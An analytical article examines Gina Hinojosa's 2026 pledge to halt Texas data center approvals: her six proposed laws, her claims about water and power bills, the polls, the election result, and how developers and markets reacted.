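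Hinojosa said in the same release that Abbott had taken $22 million from data center interests. Three days earlier, *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center donors* (Mahajan and Goldenstein, 2026) had reported a much lower total. About $5 million of that total came from donors who develop, own or operate data centers, and the rest came from people and groups with indirect financial ties. The campaign probably used a looser definition of data center interests, a longer period, or both. Its August list of donors included Elon Musk, whose connection it described as wanting to put data centers in space. The lower total is still a large sum for a governor who was regulating the industry at the time, but it does not support the $22 million figure.

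Hinojosa made the pledge in a video of about a minute that she posted on X on October 22. She said that as governor she would issue a moratorium on all data center approvals until the Legislature passed laws to protect Texans, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). Days before the vote, she was promising to "stop the data center takeover," Kearney and Crooks reported. She told the Abilene television station KTAB that her moratorium would apply to "any new permits" and last "until we pass those laws."

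### What the pledge would stop, and for how long

From July to September, Hinojosa demanded that Abbott sign an order and call lawmakers back. The most important change came in October, when she promised to issue the moratorium herself. Abbott's refusal to sign the July order therefore did not settle the matter, and the October promise is the one voters can hold her to.

She was less consistent about what would stop. In July her campaign asked for a moratorium "on data centers," while Hinojosa said "any new data centers." The Houston Chronicle understood her to want a halt to all data center construction, and KXAN, an Austin television station, reported a halt to new development. Stopping construction would idle crews at half-built sites, while a ban on new approvals would let them continue under existing permissions. The October video refers to approvals, which favors the second meaning.

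Her pledge still doesn't address a common case: a developer has permits for the first few buildings of a campus and needs more for the rest. The same problem arises when a developer adds a gas plant to an approved site or seeks a larger grid connection for a data center already running. "Any new permits" seems to cover all of these, although grid connections are not strictly permits. It is unclear whether she spoke to KTAB before or after recording the video, so the narrower wording may not have been a deliberate retreat from "all approvals."

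The condition for ending the moratorium grew stricter. In July it was to last "until the legislature meets." She cannot have meant this literally, since the campaign's headline that day referred to a session "that puts Texans first," and lawmakers will already have been meeting for a week when she takes office. By October the Legislature had to pass laws, not just meet. She did not say whether all six of her proposals had to pass, or who would judge whether a weaker bill gave Texans enough protection. A bill that ended the tax breaks and made developers pay for power lines but gave counties no veto would satisfy some of her supporters and anger others.

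### The six laws she wants

Hinojosa's proposals are campaign commitments of a sentence or two each, not draft bills. The effects of several would depend largely on how lawmakers wrote them.

Hinojosa's labor proposal would require operators to hire "skilled, licensed, union labor." It would also undo what she called "fast-track rollbacks" that let companies cut corners on safety, though she didn't name any. Her argument was about deaths on large building sites, so the rule seems aimed more at construction than at the small permanent staff of a finished data center. Texas already licenses electricians and plumbers, but requiring union membership is much harder because the state's right-to-work law forbids employers to refuse someone a job for not belonging to a union. Lawmakers could instead ask developers to sign agreements with building unions covering a whole project. Requiring this of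 private builders would still invite a challenge under federal labor law, which limits how far states can interfere in bargaining.

She also wants residents to help decide whether a data center may open near them and on what terms. The Texas Tribune described this as letting local officials negotiate with developers or reject projects. That would be a large new power for counties, which generally cannot zone land, and it would address a complaint that Hood and Hill counties had been making all year. It is unclear whether county commissioners, a city council or voters in a referendum would make the decision. She also did not say whether officials could reject a project for any reason or only for specified harms such as noise and water use. A data center can also affect people across a county line, who would have no say under a purely local system.

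Local control has some support on the right. Bret Swanson of the conservative Heritage Foundation opposes statewide bans, which he thinks could endanger trillions of dollars of investment. But in *Texas Governor's Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate* (Medeiros, 2026), he said that some communities would say yes, some would say no, and "that's probably a good thing." Developers can accept that arrangement if enough communities say yes. Senator Bettencourt's objection that hundreds of local governments would give different answers applies more strongly to power lines and pipelines, which have to cross several counties to be useful.

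Hinojosa would stop data center companies from using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which are contracts to keep information secret. Developers often ask local officials to sign them before discussing a site, so that competitors do not learn of the project and landowners do not raise their prices. Residents may then hear of a data center only when the deal is nearly done. Taken literally, her ban would also cover agreements with chip suppliers and employees, which she probably did not intend. It would free local officials to talk about what they knew, but it would not require anyone to publish anything. Hardly any developers have let ERCOT release their answers to its survey, and the public would need a separate disclosure rule to see figures that a company had never shared with local officials.

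Her proposal on costs would make companies prove that households will not pay more for electricity or water, including through "grid upgrades, transmission, and new capacity." It shifts the burden of proof from the public to the developer. That would be hard to prove. One 500 MW campus may have no detectable effect on a household's bill while fifty of them together have a large one, so the result depends on whether regulators assess projects individually or as a group. Texas also lacks the separate charge for generating capacity that some other grids have. When supply runs short, the cost shows up mostly in wholesale prices, which also move with the weather and the price of gas. A workable law would probably require developers to pay specified costs in advance instead of guaranteeing that future bills won't rise.

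On subsidies, Hinojosa wants them stopped, and her main target is the state sales tax exemption. Lawmakers first approved one in 2013 and added a more generous category for large projects in 2015, through the law she blames on Abbott. To qualify for the larger break, Medeiros reported, a data center must:

- cover at least 250,000 square feet;
- create 40 qualifying jobs;
- invest at least $500 million over five years;
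- contract for 20 MW of transmission capacity.

The comptroller's office has no power under the law to turn down a project that qualifies, according to Hinojosa's campaign.

Hinojosa has twice voted to widen these exemptions. In 2017 she voted for a bill that made the jobs requirement easier to meet by changing the definition of a qualifying job. In 2023 she voted to extend the tax break to campuses spread over separate parcels of land, but that bill died in the Senate. Her campaign did not respond to Medeiros's request for comment. A legislator can fairly change her mind about a tax break after its cost has soared, but these votes weaken her claim that Abbott alone is to blame. Ending the exemption for new applicants is simple enough, but she did not say what would happen to the property tax abatements that counties grant or to companies that already hold 20-year exemptions, which account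 for most of the money at stake in the next few years.

Her last proposal would make a water contract with a data center "unenforceable if it threatens a community's water supply." In a drought, a town could then stop deliveries without paying damages. Texas suppliers generally spread a shortage among their customers, so the change would give data centers lower priority than other customers. Someone would have to decide when a threat had begun, and the town selling the water would have a stake in that decision. The state constitution forbids laws that impair existing contracts, so the rule would be easier to defend in court for future contracts than for current ones. It would not apply to a developer who pumps groundwater from wells on the site, because that water is not supplied under a contract.

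### Her claim about water

Hinojosa said in July that data centers were "guzzling up all our water." Taken literally, this is plainly wrong. The Houston Advanced Research Center, a nonprofit, estimates that data centers accounted for under 1 percent of Texas water use in 2025, and its high projections for 2030 are roughly 3 to 7 percent. Irrigation accounts for about half. She also told the Panhandle town hall that there was no regulation of the water or electricity data centers consumed. That was an overstatement, because taking river water requires a state permit and Senate Bill 6 had set rules for large electricity users a year earlier.

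These are estimates, because the state has never had a full set of meter readings and few companies answered the PUC's survey. The projections differ mainly because nobody knows how many sites companies will build or how they will cool them. Hinojosa's charge that Texans are "being kept in the dark" is easier to support than her charge about the quantity.

A water withdrawal that is a tiny share of the state total could still be serious for a small community in a dry summer. Cheryl Shadden, a nurse practitioner who lives across from a data center in Granbury, said at Hinojosa's press conference that data centers there were taking 2.5 million gallons a day from the Brazos River and Lake Granbury. That is about 910 million gallons a year, enough for more than 8,000 homes if each uses 300 gallons a day. Her figure is a resident's claim, not a meter reading, and The Texas Tribune noted that speakers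 at the event were describing cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers.

Giles Dalby, a cattle rancher and Republican county commissioner in west Texas, worries less about how much water data centers use than about the possibility that they could get water before ranchers during rationing. Hinojosa's proposal on water contracts directly addresses that concern, at least where ranchers and data centers depend on the same supplier.

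The industry replies that cooling differs from site to site. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told The Texas Tribune (2026) in June that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution" and that companies choose sites and designs with local utilities and water providers. He is right that cooling varies. Closed-loop cooling saves water but usually takes more electricity to reject the same heat without evaporation, and some power plants evaporate water to generate that electricity. His answer is less reassuring to people who live near a site where the developer hasn't disclosed the cooling system or expected water use.

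### Her claim about electricity bills

"Guzzling up all our electricity" is also an exaggeration. The load already running that Oncor submitted to ERCOT's first batch study equals about a ninth of the grid's record demand, and data centers may account for only part of it. The more serious claim is that households pay for the industry's growth. In July, James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for US Senate, told The Texas Tribune without qualification that data centers were "jacking up utility bills across the state of Texas." Hinojosa also spoke of rising bills, and her proposed law singles out hidden costs.

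A data center can affect a household's electricity bill through the price of power and the cost of the wires that deliver it. If demand grows faster than supply, more expensive power plants run more often and wholesale prices rise for everyone. Retailers pass the increase on when customers renew their contracts.

A new data center can raise or lower what other customers pay for power lines. Suppose the high-voltage network costs $5 billion a year and customers together draw 80 GW at the busiest times. That works out to $62.50 per kilowatt of peak demand, so a 500 MW data center running at full power would pay about $31 million a year. Other customers' bills would fall if serving it added less than that to the network's annual cost, but rise if it needed a new line costing $60 million a year.

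Texas has long measured those busiest times in four 15-minute periods, one in each month from June to September. A large customer that guesses them correctly and cuts its use can avoid most of the charge, even though it relies on the network all year. Cryptocurrency mines do this readily because they lose little by switching off. AI data centers have more to lose, but some can run on their own generators for an hour. Everyone else pays what these customers avoid, including households, most of which have no practical way to do the same. Senate Bill 6 required the PUC to revisit this method.

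So far the evidence of harm in Texas is mixed. Texas households paid about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with a national average of about 17 cents, according to federal figures. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, because the fixed cost of the grid was spread over more sales. Those years came before most of the projects now in the Texas queue, and the effect on prices is different when a grid has spare capacity than when it needs new plants and lines for every large customer. Talarico's statement about the present goes beyond this evidence. Hinojosa's concern about future costs is better founded, and utilities are already planning long-distance lines that would add to those costs.

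Companies answer that they will cover those costs. Almost all the large AI data center companies have signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay utilities enough that ordinary customers' rates don't have to rise, Swanson said. In July, Texas regulators also announced rules requiring data centers to pay for the transmission equipment built for them, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act* (2026). Both measures address the cost of transmission lines better than the price of power, because a data center could pay Oncor in full for its lines and still push up the wholesale price. Swanson would prefer that data centers build their own power plants, which would do more to address the wholesale price but would leave neighbors living beside a gas plant.

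### Her plan beside Abbott's

By the fall, both candidates wanted data centers to cover their own costs and wanted new laws in 2027. They disagreed about what should happen before then, and Hinojosa pledged to halt data center approvals until the laws passed.

| | Abbott's freeze and proposals | Hinojosa's pledge and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | New grid connections in ERCOT's area, and TCEQ permits statewide | All data center approvals, or "any new permits" |
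| Until when | State agencies finish their audits (he let permits resume earlier) | The Legislature passes laws protecting residents |
| Who decides | The governor and state agencies | The governor starts the stop, and lawmakers must act before it ends |
| Tax breaks | Repeal the state sales tax exemptions | End subsidies, including the sales tax exemption |
| Local say | Developers should win local approval first | Local officials could negotiate or refuse |

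The row on local say leaves out a large difference between Hinojosa's plan and Abbott's. Under Hinojosa's plan, a county could refuse a data center. The laws Abbott proposed in June would not have given counties that power, though in August he said that a data center wanting to operate in Texas had to "first get the approval" of local people, Fortune reported. On television he blamed developers for moving in without that approval and said they had "dug their own grave," according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026).

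Abbott proposed some measures that Hinojosa did not. He wanted new data centers to bring their own power and use their own water, and he called for a ban on building them in rural neighborhoods, which Hinojosa mocked as "doublespeak that makes no sense to anyone." His June proposals also included statewide noise standards. None of her six laws mentions noise, although it was the first complaint of the Granbury residents at her July press conference. Shadden said the sound went on "24/7," and her neighbor Tom Weeks, a lifelong Republican who had voted for Abbott every time he was on the ballot, said it kept people from sleeping. A local veto might keep data centers out of other towns, but neither a veto nor a moratorium on new approvals would affect a data center already running in Granbury.

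## The election result and Hinojosa's statements after it

Hinojosa won on November 3, 2026, with 52.8 percent of the vote to Abbott's 45.7 percent, a lead of about 707,000 votes out of nearly 10 million. Abbott, who was seeking a record fourth term, had won by 11 points in 2022. In *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform*, Martin and Baddour (2026) attribute the Democratic wave in Texas "in part" to public outrage over data centers. The votes and polls support the claim that this outrage contributed, but not a much stronger claim.

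### How far data centers explain the result

Abbott received about 90,000 more votes than he had in 2022. Hinojosa received nearly 1.7 million more than Beto O'Rourke, the Democratic nominee that year. These totals don't show how many people switched parties, since new Republican voters may have replaced some who left. But they suggest that Hinojosa won mainly by adding Democratic voters rather than because Abbott's past supporters deserted him.

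Other Democrats did nearly as well. Hinojosa won by 7.1 points, Vikki Goodwin won the race for lieutenant governor by 6.1, and Sarah Eckhardt won the race for comptroller by 5.2. James Talarico beat Ken Paxton for the US Senate, and Democrats took control of Congress. The moratorium pledge probably won Hinojosa few, if any, votes that other Democrats did not get, since her lead was only about 107,000 votes larger than Goodwin's. That gap may have more to do with Abbott's record than with the pledge. But comparing Democrats with one another does not show any votes that anger over data centers brought to the whole party. Talarico had also attacked the industry over utility bills.

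Democrats had hoped the issue would win over rural Texans, who had overwhelmingly backed Republicans for decades, according to ABC News' *Texas Democrats see data centers as a winning issue* (2026). But Hinojosa built her early lead in the North Texas suburbs and at least two of the big cities, according to Guo's *Early voting favors Gina Hinojosa over Abbott in key Texas counties* (2026). Those returns left out most ballots cast on election day. Abbott won more than 90 percent of the vote in at least one county, though he may still have lost some ground in rural areas. A good test would be whether he did worse in counties with proposed data centers than in similar counties without them.

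The main rival explanation is the cost of living. Inside Climate News, which published Martin and Baddour's article, called the national result a "referendum on the economy" in another headline the same day. The two explanations overlap, because a voter who fears a higher electricity bill could be worried about both prices and data centers. Barrett (2026) wrote in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* that voters had made their power bills a ballot issue. Kearney and Crooks reported that Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, thought data centers mattered because they "connect economic development to everyday concerns." He mentioned water supplies and property rights as well as bills.

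Hinojosa also campaigned on public schools and against the political influence of wealthy donors. She could point to Elon Musk, who said he had spent $158 million promoting Paxton alone. Nobody has separated the effects of these issues on the vote, and many voters probably considered them together.

### What the polls measured

Pollsters asked about data centers in several ways. None of the questions below asks about the temporary statewide stop on approvals that Hinojosa proposed.

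| Poll | Date (2026) | People polled | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Houston | October | Likely Texas voters | Limits on the number of data centers built in the state | 79 percent in favor |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Week of the election | Registered voters | Importance of limiting construction of data centers that power AI | 42 percent called it very important or the most important issue |
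| NBC and SSRS exit poll | Election | Voters nationwide | A new data center in their community | 76 percent opposed |
| CNN voter poll | Election | Voters in the Texas governor's race | Data centers in their community | 75 percent opposed, 25 percent in favor |

Kearney and Crooks reported the Houston, Reuters/Ipsos and NBC poll results. Wilkens (2026) reported in *Jake Tapper Asks Texas Gov-Elect About Elon Musk and AI’s Future* that the CNN anchor cited his network's poll on air. Neither article gives sample sizes or margins of error. An earlier University of Texas poll found that rural respondents were the most likely to oppose a local data center.

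CNN's 75 percent does not measure support for a statewide halt, because a Texan may not want a data center next door and still want the state to have them for the jobs and tax revenue. The University of Houston's question comes closer because it concerns the whole state, but it is about a limit rather than a halt. Someone who would accept another 200 data centers and someone who would accept none could both favor a limit. So could an Abbott supporter, since he had frozen approvals himself and proposed new rules. Support for Hinojosa's moratorium could be well below 79 percent, but the table does not show by how much.

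Texans seem to oppose a local data center about as much as other Americans do, even though companies plan to build so many in Texas. But the two results may not be independent, because television networks often share exit poll data. CNN's figures also add up to 100 percent, so its poll either had no option for unsure voters or left out their answers. Some of the 75 percent may have only a mild preference.

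Opposition to data centers also crossed party lines. Only a quarter of voters in CNN's poll favored data centers in their community. Even if all of them had voted for Abbott, they would have supplied little more than half of his 45.7 percent of the vote. If the poll is accurate, at least 45 percent of Abbott's voters opposed a local data center.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes a similar national pattern. Most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. CBS found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Those who called data centers a major factor include people who would have voted the same way if no candidate had mentioned them.

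In March, Quinnipiac had found that 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, 11 points below the NBC exit poll. Opposition probably grew over the year, but the size of the increase is uncertain because Quinnipiac did not limit its sample to people who voted in November and asked specifically about AI data centers.

### The CNN interview of November 5

Hinojosa made her main post-election statement on data centers two days after the vote, in an interview with Tapper on CNN's *The Lead*. AI shares had fallen sharply that day. Tapper told her that her promise of a temporary moratorium worried investors in particular, and asked how she would weigh public opposition to data centers against the economic cost of her policies.

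She replied that Texas had always been a pro-business state but that business now had to be "a partnership that benefits Texans," Wilkens reported. She said economic growth and protection for residents were "not mutually exclusive," and that she did not hate data centers themselves but objected to how they treated Texas. Five days later, TechRadar took the headline *I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas* from that remark.

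Hinojosa said that "we will have laws to protect Texans" and that, until then, "we need to stop what we are doing with data centers," according to Reuters' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). A governor cannot guarantee such laws, since the Legislature has to pass them. Her call for a moratorium repeats her campaign position. She did not say which approvals she would stop, or which laws would be enough to end the moratorium.

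Hinojosa said data centers had moved into mostly rural communities, where "there are no rules and laws to protect Texans." As in July, this overlooked the rules Texas already has. It would have been more accurate to say that none of those rules lets a rural county refuse a data center.

*Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion* (Quasim, 2026) instead attributes the quotation to a press conference on the same Thursday. Hinojosa did hold a news conference in Austin that day, but Reuters credits the words to CNN, and Wilkens gives the question that Tapper asked just before them. Hinojosa could have said the same thing to both audiences, but a mix-up is more likely because the wording is identical.

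### Where the word "construction" comes from

Several reports after the election said Hinojosa had called for a stop to construction. She does not use the word "construction" in any of the remarks that Reuters, Wilkens and Quasim quote, though Quasim's own summary says she demanded safeguards before any further construction. On November 11, EconoTimes' *Texas Gov.-Elect Hinojosa Seeks Pause on New Data Center Construction* (2026) stated that she wanted to suspend construction and that this echoed her campaign's call to suspend approvals, but it did not quote her using the word either.

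Reporters had paraphrased her this way since the summer. On July 23, the San Antonio Current wrote that she wanted Abbott to order a moratorium on "new data center construction." So the paraphrase is poor evidence that she hardened her position after winning. Other outlets kept the narrower wording. On November 7, for example, The Dispute Index was still describing a pause on approvals.

Hinojosa's phrase "what we are doing" is vague, but "we" most naturally means the state. Texas issues permits to data centers, oversees their connection to the grid and exempts them from sales tax, but it does not build them, so she was probably talking about stopping approvals. She might also have meant stopping new certifications for the tax exemption, which her October pledge did not mention.

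Her other commitments suggest the same thing. In July she talked about blocking permits, not halting work, Fortune reported. She also wants data centers to hire union labor, and stopping construction would put many building workers, including union members, out of work. Hill County's construction ban, which drew a lawsuit and lasted less than a month, is another reason for caution.

### Stopping approvals and stopping construction

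The two kinds of moratorium differ most in how they affect projects that are already approved. The table is based on the assumptions that a stop on approvals covers new grid connections and new state permits, and that a stop on construction covers only building work.

| Project | Stop on approvals | Stop on construction |
|---|---|---|
| Data center in operation, with no building work | Keeps running | Keeps running |
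| Site under construction, with every approval it needs | Work continues | Work stops |
| Site with every approval, where work has not begun | Work can begin | Work cannot begin |
| Partly built campus that needs more permits or power | Approved buildings go ahead and later ones wait | All building stops |
| Existing warehouse that a company wants to convert | Goes ahead unless it needs a new permit or connection | Depends on whether the order covers work inside a building |
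| Project that is only a request in ERCOT's queue | Waits | Studies and permit reviews continue, but building cannot begin |

A photograph that Bickerton used shows the main Stargate campus in Abilene still under construction in late August. Microsoft will lease a 700 MW data center beside it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). Crews there could finish whatever their permits and connection agreements cover if Hinojosa halts only approvals, but not if she halts construction. A halt on construction would therefore be a much bigger threat to companies that have already invested in projects.

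A halt on approvals might not stop smaller data centers from being built in existing warehouses. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, was exploring whether to convert warehouses in Texas, Bickerton wrote, citing a report by The Information. A warehouse already has a roof and a road, and some have a usable electrical connection. Converting one may disturb too little soil to need a stormwater permit. The largest AI sites would still need far more power than an ordinary warehouse receives, so a halt would block most of them at the grid connection or at the air permit for a gas plant.

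A stop on approvals could also affect a developer who already has some of the approvals a project needs. Suppose the 500 MW ranch project in north Texas has its stormwater permit and an air permit for its own gas plant, but no grid connection. The stop would block the connection. The developer could still build the data center and run it on gas, at greater cost, or build slowly and hope the Legislature acts. Lenders may not like either plan, so the stop could halt some construction without forbidding it.

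Stopping construction could affect early-stage projects less than stopping approvals. During a construction halt, ERCOT could keep studying connections and TCEQ could keep reviewing permits, so a developer years from breaking ground might lose no time. Stopping approvals would delay that preparatory work. Hinojosa could order both, which would hold projects back the most, but her October pledge covers only approvals.

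Whether Hinojosa stops approvals or construction matters more as January 19 approaches. TCEQ resumed issuing permits in mid-November, which gives developers about two months to obtain them before she takes office. A stop on construction would still affect a project that gets its last approval in that time, but a stop on approvals would not. Hinojosa warned in July that Abbott was giving developers time to get their projects in first, and her own pledge now does the same. The continuing stop on new grid connections limits this opportunity for projects that depend on ERCOT, but not for sites that plan to generate their own power.

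### Her statements after the interview

On November 11, Political Wire's *Gina Hinojosa Softens Stance On Blocking Elon Musk* (2026) repeated a Fox News report that Hinojosa was taking a "more conciliatory tone" toward Musk. The report quoted her as saying that Texas could have "a strong working relationship" with him and his companies. She had already said this on CNN six days earlier, adding that it had to be "on our terms."

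The softening is easy to exaggerate, since in the same interview she called selling part of Boca Chica State Park to SpaceX "unacceptable." It concerned Musk's businesses in general and a possible land sale. She did not offer to exempt any data center from the moratorium, including the one SpaceX has proposed at Starbase.

At the Austin news conference on November 5, Hinojosa said she had spoken to the executive director of the state parks agency and requested "that no action be taken" on the Boca Chica sale during the transition, Reuters reported. A governor-elect cannot give orders to a state agency, but its director has good reason to listen to the next governor. Neither Reuters nor Quasim mentions a similar request to TCEQ about data center permits. Eight days after the news conference, Abbott's office cleared TCEQ to resume issuing those permits.

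She also told reporters she was interviewing candidates to replace Mike Morath, the state education commissioner, according to Quasim. This fits her campaign, which put public schools first, and suggests she had begun planning personnel changes within days of winning. Her appointments to the agencies that deal with data centers would be better evidence about the moratorium than another interview.

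By November 12, reporters were asking how Democrats would carry out their promises to control the industry, as Walden (2026) did in *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*. The November 5 accounts by Reuters, Wilkens and Quasim report no definition of an approval, no exemption for sites already under construction and no meeting between Hinojosa and data center companies. It is unclear whether she or her transition team settled any of these points later in November. Unless they did, the October pledge to stop "all data center approvals" is the most specific wording developers have.

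## How developers and investors responded

Abbott's freeze had been in place for three months when Hinojosa won, and the largest companies had responded politely in public. By August 10, 2026, a week after he stopped new grid connections, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon had pledged to address concerns about their energy and water use, according to *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation* (Weber, 2026). Abbott's campaign also counted Microsoft among the companies that had embraced his standards.

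These companies had little to lose by praising the audit. They can afford to pay for their own power lines, and they would benefit if the audit cleared speculators out of the interconnection queue. Abbott also planned to seek new data center laws in 2027, which gave them another reason to stay on good terms with him. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy watchers questioned how much the audit would curb the industry's growth, given its missing details and the companies' eagerness to support it.

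Several people in the data center business had given Abbott money. Rhett Bennett, whose company Black Mountain builds data centers across Texas, gave $500,000, according to an August 11 statement from Gina Hinojosa's campaign. Harlan Crow gave $250,000 in April, three months after Crow Holdings announced a deal to build a data center in Dallas. Ed Roski Jr., whose firm leases Texas warehouses to Google, gave $1 million the same month. Crow and Roski gave well before the freeze, so their donations don't show what they thought of it.

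Texas had begun to lose its appeal before Hinojosa won. On election day, industry panelists in Virginia said that the state had stopped being the easiest place to build after a September order on permits from Governor Greg Abbott, who had spent years recruiting the industry.

### Company statements after November 3

The Data Center Coalition, the trade group that had defended the industry before Texas lawmakers, said after the election result that its members would keep building, according to The Dispute Index. Companies with approved sites could do so even if Hinojosa halted new approvals. The statement is weak evidence of how many new Texas projects members will start, because each company decides that for itself.

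Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, told a Wall Street Journal conference on November 4 that building data centers in the US was "going to be harder," Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. She added that every hyperscaler (a company such as Amazon or Google that runs huge data centers around the world) was now asking whether it needed to build abroad. She described building abroad as a way to hedge enormous investments.

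McCormick was talking about the whole country, and in the remarks Oreskovic quotes she named no Texas project that Meta would move. Her comment was probably more than lobbying. A company that wants looser rules has an interest in saying it might leave, but telling shareholders that construction will get harder is not good publicity for Meta. The threat to go abroad is more credible for sites needed in 2030 than for sites needed in 2027, because a foreign site also takes years to plan, power and build.

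OpenAI and Oracle have less freedom to leave because their main Stargate campus in Abilene is already under construction. A halt to approvals would mainly threaten later additions there. The effect on Google's $40 billion commitment to Texas is harder to assess, but a program of that size almost certainly includes buildings that still need permits or power.

Microsoft was also tightening oversight of some projects from Nebius, IREN and Nscale, which supply it with computing capacity, according to a Bloomberg News report cited in The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). All three are "neoclouds," younger companies that rent out computing power for AI and often borrow heavily to build it. The Straits Times does not connect the decision to Texas, and late deliveries or weak finances would explain it just as well.

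### Elon Musk's remark, plans and spending

Early on November 4, Musk wrote on X, "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now," Kearney and Crooks reported. An orbital data center would not need a TCEQ permit or an ERCOT connection, but it would need rockets, which Musk's company SpaceX sells. He had been promoting the idea since before the election, so the post was at least partly a sales pitch. It did not announce a change to any project in Texas.

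By July 2026, SpaceXAI had looked at several Texas sites for a data center that could match or exceed its two in the Memphis area, which together have about 1 GW of computing capacity, according to Bickerton, citing The Information. SpaceX has also proposed a $24 billion data center at Starbase. In August, Abbott announced that SpaceX would spend another $16.8 billion on a chip factory in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. Hinojosa's pledge does not cover chip factories, even those that make chips for data centers.

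Published totals for Musk's election spending range from $500,000 to $474 million because they count different things:

- $500,000 is a contribution he made to Abbott's campaign in May, which Gina Hinojosa's campaign listed in August. It leaves out anything he gave later.
- $158 million is what he spent to promote Ken Paxton for US Senate.
- $224 million is CNBC's figure for his spending in Texas.
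- $474 million is CNBC's minimum for his spending on Republican candidates nationwide.

The larger totals probably include the smaller ones, so adding them would count some money twice. If CNBC counted the Paxton money the same way, Musk spent about $66 million on other Texas races. None of these figures measures what he spent because of data centers, since he had many other reasons to back Republicans.

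### The market fall of November 5

On November 4, the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 3 percent, its best performance after a midterm in 44 years, but shares in companies that supply data centers fell. The power producer Vistra lost 14 percent and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13 percent, according to Gioino (2026) in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. In early trading that day, IREN fell 5.9 percent, the neocloud CoreWeave 5.4 percent and Galaxy Digital, which owns a campus in West Texas, 4.3 percent. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Texas Blue Wave Could Threaten 27% Of Planned U.S. Data Center Power*, noted that the neoclouds with the largest Texas operations had fallen the most.

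On November 5 the selling spread to most of the technology sector. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, 11.9 percent below its October record. The chipmaker AMD fell 17.3 percent, CoreWeave 9.8 percent and Nvidia 9.3 percent. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, each lost between 2 and 4 percent. Estimates of the market value lost by the Nasdaq-100, a narrower index of large companies, range from $2.3 trillion to $2.5 trillion.

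Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, told investors that the buildout would slow because of "the political map especially in the state of Texas," Oreskovic reported. Ives now expected growth in the technology industry's capital spending to peak in 2027, a year or two earlier than he had thought. Simeon Wallis of Aprio Wealth Management named Georgia and Ohio alongside Texas. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at JonesTrading, pointed to the number of governorships Democrats had won.

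Other reports attributed the Nasdaq's fall to the Democratic victory in Congress. Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*, wrote that investors expected more regulation and more oversight by Congress. The Straits Times added that higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller AI companies to raise money.

CoreWeave's share price fell by at least half between October 6 and November 5. It fell about 18 percent in the two days after the vote, so it must have lost nearly 40 percent before election day. On November 5, the annual cost of insuring the company's debt against default reached a record of almost 12.7 percent of the amount insured, a level that possible delays to some permits in one state would not usually cause.

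None of these analysts estimated how much of the Nasdaq's fall was due to Texas, but other evidence suggests it was a minor part. The broader market rose on November 4, when investors already knew who had won in Texas. Arm and Qualcomm, two chip designers, fell about 11 percent on November 5 after weak technology earnings. Applied Digital, a developer that Morgan Stanley considered less exposed to Texas, lost more than 14 percent that day, and so did Cipher Digital, which the bank put among the most exposed. If Texas had been investors' main worry, Cipher should have fallen noticeably more. The losses of November 4 are better evidence of a Texas effect, though voters in Ohio and elsewhere had also just approved limits on data centers.

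Goldman Sachs estimated that Texas accounts for about 25 percent of planned US data center capacity, and that all the states where Democrats could restrict development account for about 45 percent (Reuters, *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep*, 2026). Texas therefore has more than half of the capacity that worried investors. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the capacity expected to open nationwide in 2028 at risk. Ives expected companies to drop at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the US, or 80 to 100 sites. These forecasts were made within two days of the election, and capacity "at risk" may only be delayed.

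### The companies analysts consider most exposed

Morgan Stanley and the investment bank Baird assessed different parts of the industry, Reuters reported.

| Company | Business | Analysts' view |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher Digital | Former bitcoin miner that develops AI data centers | Among the developers most exposed to Texas (Morgan Stanley) |
| MARA Holdings | Bitcoin miner moving into AI | Among the developers most exposed to Texas (Morgan Stanley) |
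| SEI | Probably Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a supplier of on-site power | Among the developers most exposed to Texas (Morgan Stanley) |
| Galaxy Digital | Cryptocurrency finance and data centers | Among the developers most exposed to Texas (Morgan Stanley) |
| Innio | Gas engines | Most exposed equipment maker (Morgan Stanley) |
| Oracle | Software and cloud computing | Could suffer from construction delays or moratoriums (Baird) |
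| CoreWeave | Neocloud | Could suffer from construction delays or moratoriums (Baird) |
| Applied Digital, TeraWulf | Data center developers | Less exposed to Texas and possibly more insulated (Morgan Stanley) |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | Limited impact because its customers are spread out (Morgan Stanley) |

Reuters credits J.P. Morgan with a list of vulnerable power companies that includes Vistra and NRG, but Bickerton implies that the list came from Morgan Stanley.

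Former bitcoin miners are prominent on Morgan Stanley's list because many came to Texas for cheap electricity and now hope to earn more by hosting AI chips. A halt could hurt them, but it could also help those that already have large grid connections, which rivals could not obtain during the halt. J.P. Morgan's analysts likewise wrote that, across the market, higher hurdles would give approved projects "a significant advantage."

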